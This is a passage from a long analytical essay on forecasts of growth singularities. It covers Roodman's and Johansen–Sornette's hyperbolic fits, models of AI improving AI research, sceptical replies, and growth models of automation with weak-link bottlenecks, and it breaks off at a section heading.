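Johansen and Sornette first fitted a plain hyperbola, which gave a singularity date of 2078 for population and 2067 or 2068 for the two longest stock indexes. They then added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, and the best fit for population became 2056, with a second solution at 2079. They repeated this fit with a few data points added or removed, set aside one version that disagreed with the rest, and reported 2052, give or take ten years. That margin applies only to the curve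 with oscillations, and the plain hyperbola's 2078 is well outside it. For world output, they tried 2040, 2050 and 2060 instead of estimating a date, and found that all three fitted well enough.

They also used a curve with a singularity in 2053 to predict that the Dow Jones index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600 and 2025 at about 48,000.

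### Roodman's distribution of dates

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected that earlier fits added random errors to a smooth curve without letting them affect later growth. Under hyperbolic growth, a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth because it changes the size of the economy. Roodman used a method from finance that carries shocks at every moment forward, which produces a probability distribution of dates.

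Roodman's preferred data, which run from 10,000 BC to 2019, give an r of 1.55 and a median singularity date of 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of explosive growth (30% a year or more) by 2043.

Roodman also reported how the result changes with the data.

| Data | r | Median date |
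|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BC (preferred) | 1.55 | 2047 |
| Same, older figures revised downward | 1.49 | 2050 |
| Same, older figures revised upward | 1.62 | 2043 |
| World output since 1 million BC, one figure a decade after 1950 | 1.63 | 2041 |
| World output since 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred data, stopping in 2000 | 1.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's output figures since 10,000 BC, stopping in 2000 | 1.52 | 2022 |
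| World population since 10,000 BC | About 1.5 | 2175 |

Fitting the model to the preferred data only up to 2000 gives a median singularity date of 2031, which was then 31 years away. Adding the observations through 2019 moves the median sixteen years later, to 2047, which was 28 years away in 2019.

By the formula for T, 3% growth and an r of 1.55 put the singularity about 60 years away, but Roodman's median date is only 28 years after his last observation. A singularity that soon would require the world economy to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice its actual rate. Roodman's model attributes the shortfall to a run of bad luck and projects an immediate return to the curve. Starting from the actual growth rate with the same r puts the singularity in the 2080s.

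The model also implies a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that growth never explodes. No body of historical evidence could justify such confidence. The figure rests on the assumption that the same few constants have governed growth for 12,000 years and always will. When Roodman added just three older observations and yearly figures after 1950, the model implied a 98% chance, starting from a million years ago, that humanity would never take off.

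### The break around 1960

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *1960* (2019) plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates. For most of history, the doubling times fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in the 21st century, but they departed from it around 1960. Roodman found the same break between his model and the data. Output was progressively higher within the model's predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, then progressively lower within it at each observation from 1960 onward.

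The most likely explanation is the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that accompanies rising incomes. Worldwide, women had an average of five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at around 2.1% a year in about 1970. In an article for Open Philanthropy, Roodman writes that advances in farming once increased the population but changed living standards little, whereas in the last century people have had fewer children and higher incomes. Kremer's loop depended on higher output supporting more people, who would then have more ideas. If richer societies don't have more children, a bigger economy no longer produces more inventors in the same way.

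This seriously weakens the case for the fitted dates, because the mechanism that justified the hyperbola has largely stopped working. It also makes it hard to attribute the slow growth since 1960 to bad luck.

Johansen and Sornette argued that real systems never reach a mathematical singularity, because friction and finite size intervene first. A spinning coin, for instance, wobbles faster and faster as it settles, then stops. They interpreted the slowdown in population growth after 1970 as a sign that humanity was already entering the transition. But if both faster and slower growth count as evidence for the singularity, population data can hardly count against it. They were also vague about what would follow, suggesting a severe recession, an economy in balance with nature, or renewed growth through the settlement of space. Andrey Korotayev, who also finds that hyperbolic curves fit the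 distant past very well, thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point after which change slows.

Roodman's better reply is that steady growth is itself hard to explain. American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though the country's population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7% a year. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, such as technology or population, grows at a fixed rate. If every input depends on output, growth almost always either speeds up or dies away. Two centuries of steady growth could therefore be a temporary departure from the longer pattern.

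This is a good reason not to assume that growth of 2% or 3% will last forever, but it does not support a particular date, or even a particular direction. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up to one of his simulations, output began to explode and then collapsed to zero. He takes the 2047 result mainly as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has recently looked. As quoted in a Vox newsletter, he considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, which "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big".

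### How much of the ancient record is data

Nobody measured world output before modern times. For 10,000 BC and earlier, Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person. Between then and 1500 he had income estimates for only two dates, the years 1 and 1000, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His output figures before 1500 therefore depend largely on population estimates. They show income per person falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, although historians think European survivors became richer.

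De Long made the stronger assumption that population growth and income had been related over the past million years as they were between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. He used that relationship to estimate earlier incomes. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in De Long's data rises roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which is an r of 2. But because De Long derived the early incomes from population growth, the output figures add little independent evidence to the population figures.

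The population figures are also uncertain. Historians have often copied and adjusted one another's estimates, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. One widely used database gives a margin of error of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Hanson's early data relied on an estimate of half a million people at some time between 500,000 and a million years ago. Roodman recalculated that estimate from the population density and inhabited area in the original article and got 9.65 million.

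Roodman's median date hardly changed when he revised the older figures up or down. But he revised them all in the same direction each time, so the test does not cover errors that differ from one century to the next. Such errors matter most for growth rates, which are calculated by comparing neighbouring estimates.

### Garfinkel and his critics

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to output from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He doubted that the data can establish this. Radiocarbon dates suggest that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions, and it is unclear whether growth was speeding up much before the Industrial Revolution. The data are also too poor to clearly distinguish steady acceleration from a few sudden jumps. Garfinkel thought the most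 likely alternative was that growth in each era was irregular, with a rough ceiling on its speed.

In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether r equals 2, whereas any r above 1 leads to a singularity. He is right, so the mathematical result holds, but a lower r also means a later date for a given rate of growth. Roodman conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. His own model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gives only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it actually was in 1820.

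He added that growth in episodes would not rule out a singularity. If each of Hanson's modes lasts for a similar number of doublings and grows a hundred times faster than the last, each also lasts about a hundredth as long, so infinitely many modes fit into a finite time. The arithmetic is correct, but it extends a pattern with two transitions to infinitely many. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, responded to the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes. He still thought accelerating growth was a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data, but said he was far from confident, and greater confidence is hard to justify on this evidence.

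### AI as population

Hyperbolic growth might return if something other than people could do the inventing. Alexander argues that slower population growth cancelled the singularity because societies could no longer turn wealth into researchers at the old rate, and that AI might let them do so again. A richer economy would build more computers, which would run more AI researchers, whose discoveries would make the economy richer still. Copying a program takes far less time than raising and educating a child, so this loop could run much faster than Kremer's.

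In 2001, Johansen and Sornette showed that a growth model can reach a singularity even with a fixed population, as technology and capital build on each other. In their model, the pace of discovery depends on the stock of knowledge raised to one power and on capital raised to another, and a singularity occurs whenever the two powers add up to more than 1. At the time, research equipment still needed people to use it. The argument for an AI-driven singularity is that AI could let capital do the research itself, but that also depends on how well AI systems can improve their successors.

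In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how such a change might show up in the growth figures. If the automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about ten a year or two later. World growth could look normal for years while the automated sector was small, and then rise quickly.

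If AI restarts the loop in this way, the timing will depend on when machines can do research without people and how cheaply firms can run more of them. Neither can be estimated from the population of the ancient world. A growth explosion in 2047 would support the idea that growth feeds on itself, but the match with Roodman's median would be mostly a coincidence.

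## Models of AI that improves AI

Kremer's loop slowed when rising incomes stopped leading to more children. In models of AI research, copies of a program take the place of additional people. A better program lets the same computers run more or faster AI researchers, which then improve the program again. The models show when this loop would speed up and whether it could reach a mathematical singularity.

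### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, published one of the first models of AI that improves AI in 1985. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a simple version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI programs then take over the engineers' work. Each doubling makes the programs twice as fast, so successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, after which computers would be infinitely fast.

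Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double with each generation to produce a singularity, as long as the durations of the rounds add up to a finite total. If speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is a hundred times as fast as the first, the total is about 1.6 times the length of the first round. If speed grows in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is just ten times as fast, the durations shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, and their sum grows without limit. The machines would still improve forever, but they wouldn't reach a singularity at any finite date.

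### The research equation

Solomonoff's series ignores the possibility that each doubling is harder than the last. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed what has become a standard way to include it:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ measures the stepping-on-toes effect, in which researchers duplicate one another's work. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress. With a λ of 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast.

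The exponent β measures the fishing-out effect, in which people find the easy ideas first. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β). If β is 1, every doubling of technology halves the growth rate achieved by a fixed number of researchers. Growth therefore fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Economists call this model semi-endogenous because research produces the growth, but population growth from outside the model has to sustain it.

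AI could supply the extra researchers from inside the model. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the available computing power. If programs can do everything that human researchers do, the size of the workforce is proportional to CA, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many copies. Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

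When computing power is fixed, this is the equation behind the doomsday curves, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. A 1% improvement in software raises the growth rate by about λ% because the workforce gets larger, and lowers it by about β% because the next idea is harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if λ exceeds β and exponential if they are equal. If λ is smaller, software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

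Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the researchers in the model become more numerous but not cleverer. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. A ratio above 1 means a fully automated loop speeds up. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that past progress in software makes a ratio above 1 plausible. In a simulation published the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, which leaves a large chance of no intelligence explosion.

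*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would slow down.

Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the next doublings take about 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 19 months, when the model reaches a mathematical singularity.

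The average λ is questionable because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. This is the opposite of stepping on toes, and Ord's account of Jones's equation limits λ to 1 or less. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio delays the singularity modestly, from 19 months to about 26. But the calculation also requires the returns to hold while software becomes several hundred times as efficient.

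Chan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who published in each subfield, which may miss people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed. Computing power also grew rapidly during the period they studied, so they may have credited researchers with gains that came from bigger computers. That would make the ratio too high for a loop in which computing power stays fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make the ratio too low.

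The jump in research labour would also be far outside past experience. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens for tasks taking up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million artificial researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Economists have checked the research equation only against growth of a few percent a year, so they have no evidence on what happens when a field suddenly goes from thousands of researchers to millions.

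### Progress in rounds

The research equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, someone has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. Ord shows that this delay makes a mathematical singularity much harder to reach.

If every round of improvement takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so ability is finite at every date, no matter how large the gains become. For example, a system whose ability was squared every month would improve very fast without reaching a singularity.

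Ord proves that, if the generation time can shrink, a singularity occurs exactly when the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to an unlimited amount. If generation times shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies ability by an astronomical factor. If they shrink only slightly faster, a singularity occurs even if the gains keep getting smaller, as long as the sum of the gains is unlimited. Solomonoff's example meets both conditions because each round takes half as long as the last.

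Ord thinks the length of a generation will almost certainly reach a minimum. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but it can improve only so much without changing the model itself. Better training methods take months, and a new technology for printing circuits on chips can take decades. He therefore expects three phases. AI first shortens the generations, which makes growth faster than exponential. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential at a much higher rate than before. It finally levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

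So faster-than-exponential growth normally doesn't produce a singularity. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity if the pattern continues. Neither does Kurzweil's double exponential growth. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, he preferred it partly because he could not see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

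Ord's result weakens the case for precise blow-up dates much more than the case for an intelligence explosion. He notes that a constant tenfold speed-up, which wouldn't change the shape of the curve, would still pack a decade of progress into each year and could be dangerous. A singularity in one measure can also be harmless. For example, a machine that stops making mistakes has an infinite average time between failures without being infinitely intelligent.

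### Random timing and early warning

Li and colleagues assume that improvements arrive at random, but more often as the software becomes more capable. In their model, this randomness does not change the threshold, so an explosion is still certain if λ exceeds β and impossible otherwise. It does widen the range of possible dates, by an amount that depends on whether progress consists of many small improvements or a few large ones.

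The table takes λ and β from Chan and colleagues' calculation. Its last two columns concern an observer who must decide whether progress is accelerating or merely exponential, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

| Size of each improvement | Mean months to singularity | 5% to 95% range | Mean months until detection | Mean months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
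| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer needs 130 small improvements to reach a verdict but still has most of the time left. If each improvement is a doubling, nine are enough, but they take up nearly all the time. A real observer would do worse, because the one in the model sees every improvement as it happens and knows in advance the starting rate and how sharp any acceleration would be.

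Waiting longer doesn't make the forecast more precise in relative terms either, because the remaining time and the uncertainty about it shrink together as the singularity approaches. If each improvement is a doubling, a government that needs twelve months to respond and wants a 95% chance of being ready must begin while the doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so under these assumptions the government would have to begin before AI had fully taken over the research.

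Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. They also find, like Ord, that a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it removes the singularity. With a three-month delay, software efficiency stays finite, but the total number of times it has doubled grows twofold about every six months.

### Sceptics on diminishing returns

The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a machine could improve itself forever without becoming much more intelligent. If each gain is half the one before, endless improvements might only double its intelligence. This is Solomonoff's series applied to the gains instead of the durations, and it doesn't meet Ord's requirement that the gains add up to an unlimited amount. Walsh's example proves that Good was wrong to assume self-improvement guarantees an explosion,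 but it is not evidence that real gains would shrink that quickly.

Walsh also objected that thinking faster is different from thinking better, since a dog with a much faster brain still couldn't play chess. This is a fair criticism of models that count only the number of researchers. However, Chan and colleagues use a similar point to argue that these models could underestimate the true returns. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, making researchers more capable matters more than the models assume.

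In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. In his view, a brilliant person raised without language or schooling would invent little, and civilisation, rather than any single brain, builds new technology. He added that science is already a self-improving system, in which better tools produce better tools, yet it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while its resources grew exponentially.

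The argument about lone brains is weaker now, because current models of an intelligence explosion involve millions of cooperating programs that inherit most of what people have written down. Chollet's comparison with science is stronger, but it depends on how one measures progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have gained rating points at a roughly steady pace. The rating scale is logarithmic, so the same gains amount to exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

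Chollet later put more weight on learning, defining intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A program can perform very well on tasks it has practised and still lack this efficiency. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that aims to speed up science with AI. This is compatible with his essay, which argued against runaway progress but did not rule out a contribution from machines.

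The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* makes the most systematic case against the claim, as Riley Harris summarises it, that AI will become many times more intelligent than any human within years or months. Thorstad thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. One of his main reasons for doubt is that maintaining Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

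At one doubling every two years, the period contained about 21 doublings, so each required about 14% more research effort than the last. If AI did all the research, each doubling of computing power would supply 100% more research effort. In the research equation, these figures imply a ratio λ/β of about five, far above the threshold. This overstates the case for an explosion, because the effort included expensive equipment that more programs cannot replace. But the comparison shows that ideas can get much harder to find without stopping an explosion, as long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

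Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This argument has the same problem as Chollet's, since it depends on the choice of scale. But it is a good reason not to treat gains in software efficiency as equal gains in intelligence.

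Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers is more successful. Chalmers had argued that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence included the gap between Alan Turing, who helped design the first computers, and an average person. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the relationship holds at one level of intelligence, while an explosion requires it to hold at every higher level too. Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad, because no measurement over a limited range can establish that a process will reach a singularity, though no such measurement can rule one out either.

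One commenter on Harris's summary objected that once AI can replace most labour, standard growth models produce hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns. Another replied that diminishing returns are not decisive in the paper, which only requires arguments strong enough to outweigh them. Both are right, so the remaining question is whether AI can replace everything that research needs.

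### Computing power, people and time

AI researchers need computers to run experiments as well as ideas to test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how well extra thinking can make up for a fixed amount of computing power. The answer turns on the elasticity of substitution between the two:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
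|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ exceeds β |
| Exactly 1 | λ, multiplied by labour's weight in research, exceeds β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. If it were true, even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion.

The elasticity estimate used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, one for each company and year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond by using far more computing per employee, computing and labor are good substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would permit an explosion.

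They then considered that researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best current ones. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose even as computing got cheaper. When they counted experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

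The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption alone makes the number of full-size experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments to predict what will work at full size. Researchers already do this to some extent, and better methods might let AI systems do it more reliably. Whitfill and Wu do not show that a software explosion is likely or unlikely, but they identify the measurement that would help most.

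*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of human labour as well as computing power. A labour shortage could hold up progress if AI can do some parts of the research process but not others. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and nothing could proceed without it, the whole process would become at most ten times as fast, even if machines did the rest instantly.

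That limit rises as the human share falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates software improvements that let AI do existing tasks more efficiently from those that reduce the set of tasks only people can do. According to Chan and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that sufficiently fast automation in both software and hardware could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

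Some steps in research take time, however well they are chosen. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that differ only in how well they choose which hypothesis to test. Even an agent that always chose the best option needed about 9 units of time when tests were quick and about 900 when each test took a hundred times as long. This result follows largely from Luuk's assumption that intelligence never shortens a test, although a clever researcher can often devise a quicker one. The simulation still illustrates why Ord expects a floor on generation times. Luuk accepts that purely digital research, which includes much of the work on AI, faces weaker limits of this kind than biology or engineering.

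### What Chan and colleagues claim

Twenty-two people wrote the September 2026 paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation of their earlier work.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI progress speeding up enough to compress years of advances into months or less. They argue that current evidence is consistent with one and that governments should prepare for it, but they don't give a probability or a date. They expect AI systems to automate most research and development at AI companies within a few years, and think full automation in that time deserves to be taken seriously. They say productivity gains so far are too small to start an explosion.

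Their claim is about AI and does not predict how fast the world economy would grow. They acknowledge that even AI systems far more capable than people might not greatly accelerate technology in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. They also expect physical limits to push the returns below the threshold eventually, so they do not claim that anything becomes infinite.

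They recommend that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. This would directly improve the models, because economists need those figures to estimate the returns properly and only the companies have them at present.

### A date in the 2040s

The research equation starts from the moment when AI can do all the research. With the central estimates, an explosion follows within about two years. A singularity in 2045 would then require full automation in about 2043, but the equation doesn't determine when full automation will happen.

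The alternative is that automation comes soon and the loop speeds up very slowly. Software efficiency already doubles every few months, so by the formula for the time left on a hyperbola, a wait of nineteen years would need an exponent of about 1.03. λ would have to exceed β by only 0.03, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. Li and colleagues calculate that if the returns follow one of Ho and Whitfill's wide intervals, there is a 26% chance that no explosion ever happens. If one does happen, it has an even chance of coming within about 17 months of full automation and only a 7% chance of taking longer than ten years.

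People who expect automation soon therefore expect an intelligence explosion well before Kurzweil's date of 2045. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could complete research projects that last several months. If those extrapolations hold and the returns are as high as the central estimates, the explosion will come long before 2045.

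These models would most plausibly produce an explosion in the 2040s if a shortage of computing power slowed the software loop. Progress would then have to wait for new chips, factories and power stations. If each round took three years, only six would fit between 2026 and 2045, and even doubling ability in every round would produce a 64-fold gain. The date would depend on how quickly companies could build and pay for the hardware, which the software models hold fixed by design.

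## Models of an economy in which machines can do the work

AI could keep improving AI for some time without much increasing the output of farms, hospitals and building sites. Growth economists model what happens to total output when machines can replace workers throughout the economy. In most of their models, growth could explode if machines did all the work. The models differ on how fast output would grow while people still did some of it.

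### Workers that firms can build

In a standard growth model, output depends on labour, on capital such as machines and buildings, and on the level of technology. Firms can reinvest output in more machines but not in more people. If labour accounts for 70% of production and capital for 30%, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 23%. Each round of investment adds less than the last, and growth slows to a rate set by technological progress and population growth.

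AI that could do any job would remove this limit, because firms could buy additional workers as well as additional machines. Doubling both doubles output, which pays for twice as much investment, so growth doesn't slow down. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out how fast such an economy would grow even if technology stood still. Growth reaches the explosive rate of 30% a year if

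c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost in dollars of the computing needed to do one person's work and s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimated c at about $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and assuming that a brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second. A savings rate of 20% is then enough, which is normal for a rich country. If the computers lost 30% of their value each year, the economy would have to save about 40%, as some East Asian countries have done.

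The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. If performance per dollar kept growing at 49% a year, it would make up for an error of that size in about six years. The calculation also leaves out robots, which are a bigger problem. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot at around $100,000, and adding one for every worker would raise the required savings rate to 83%. The argument is therefore much stronger for office work than for construction, unless robots become far cheaper.

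Doubling a country's population doubles its output without making anyone richer. AI workers, however, don't consume, so a fixed number of people would have to absorb all the extra output, and they would want better goods and services, not just more of the same. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this makes explosive growth harder if AI cannot speed up research. But they point out that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without new technology.

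### Adding research to the model

If AI also speeds up research, growth can become hyperbolic. Suppose that output is Y = AK^γ, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and γ measures how strongly output responds to that stock. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth is hyperbolic if

γ + λ/β > 1

where λ/β is the returns to research effort, as in the models of AI research. They use an estimate of 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, far below the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for AI software. Capital earns about 40% of American income, so γ is now around 0.4 and the sum is 0.72, too low for an explosion. If machines could replace all labour, γ would rise to about 1 and the sum to 1.32. A software loop running on fixed hardware needs returns above 1 because only the software improves. An economy that can also build more computers and robots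 can manage with much lower returns.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of automation. In its model, growth can explode if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas, but it can also stay modest when automation is nearly complete. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's 2020 review of the field found models with outcomes ranging from a moderate acceleration in growth to infinite output at a finite date. The outcome depends mainly on how well capital replaces labour and whether machines also do research.

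Some models produce growth rates. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Hanson calculated in 2001 that growth would rise from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which he assumed computing would improve. In GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, investors choose how much computing power to build, and more computing power lets AI take over more tasks. Its growth rates depend on the user's settings, above all on how much computing power full automation is assumed to require.

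### Tasks that machines cannot do

The main objection from economists is that a few tasks which resist automation can hold back everything else. Take an economy with two equally weighted tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts done of each task:

Y = 1/(0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

Both tasks start at 1, so output also starts at 1. Machines then raise productivity in the first task but not in the second.

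| Productivity in the first task | Output if workers stay put | Second task's share of spending if they stay put | Output if workers can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 2.31 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 3.31 |
| Infinite | 2 | 100% | 4 |

When the first task becomes infinitely productive, its term in the formula vanishes and output only doubles. The third column shows the Baumol effect, in which further improvements to the first task hardly matter once nearly all spending goes to the second. If everyone who did the first task can switch to the second, output doubles again because twice as many people are doing the only work left.

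Erdil and Besiroglu then consider an economy with many tasks, where workers can again move from one task to another. With the same elasticity of 0.5, fully automating some tasks multiplies output by 1/f², where f is the fraction of tasks that still need people. If that fraction is a tenth, output rises a hundredfold. Even if tasks could not replace one another at all, output would rise tenfold, because ten times as many people could do each remaining task. Erdil and Besiroglu think a hundredfold rise would probably involve explosive growth unless it took much longer than a decade.

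Their formula also shows how automation can approach 100% while growth stays ordinary. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, however few tasks remain. For output to grow by 30% a year, machines must take over about 12% of the remaining tasks each year. The formula makes the optimistic assumption that machine labour for automated tasks is unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American workforce.

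### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones, whose research equation underlies the models of an intelligence explosion, calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

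*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, uses software as an example. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. With the weights changed to 2% and 98%, the formula for two tasks implies that unlimited free software would add only about 2% to output.

The post also reports an illustration in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by just 19%. The two-task example gives the same 19% if the elasticity is 0.2 instead of 0.5 and nobody changes jobs. If the displaced workers could move to the other task, output would rise by almost 140%. Weak links could therefore limit output severely or fairly mildly, depending on the elasticity and on how easily people change occupations.

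The models depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is not well known. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour, but this can differ from the elasticity between tasks, because firms respond to cheaper machines partly by using them for new tasks. Some estimates based on occupations are above 1. If the elasticity between tasks is that high, no single task would limit output.

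Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for weak links in American data. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no tasks beyond those already automated in 1950. Better machines for a fixed set of tasks contributed little, as the weak-link argument implies. Most of the growth came from giving more tasks to machines, so AI could speed growth up considerably if it automates tasks faster. The evidence is rather fragile, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to establish which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

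### If machines could do everything

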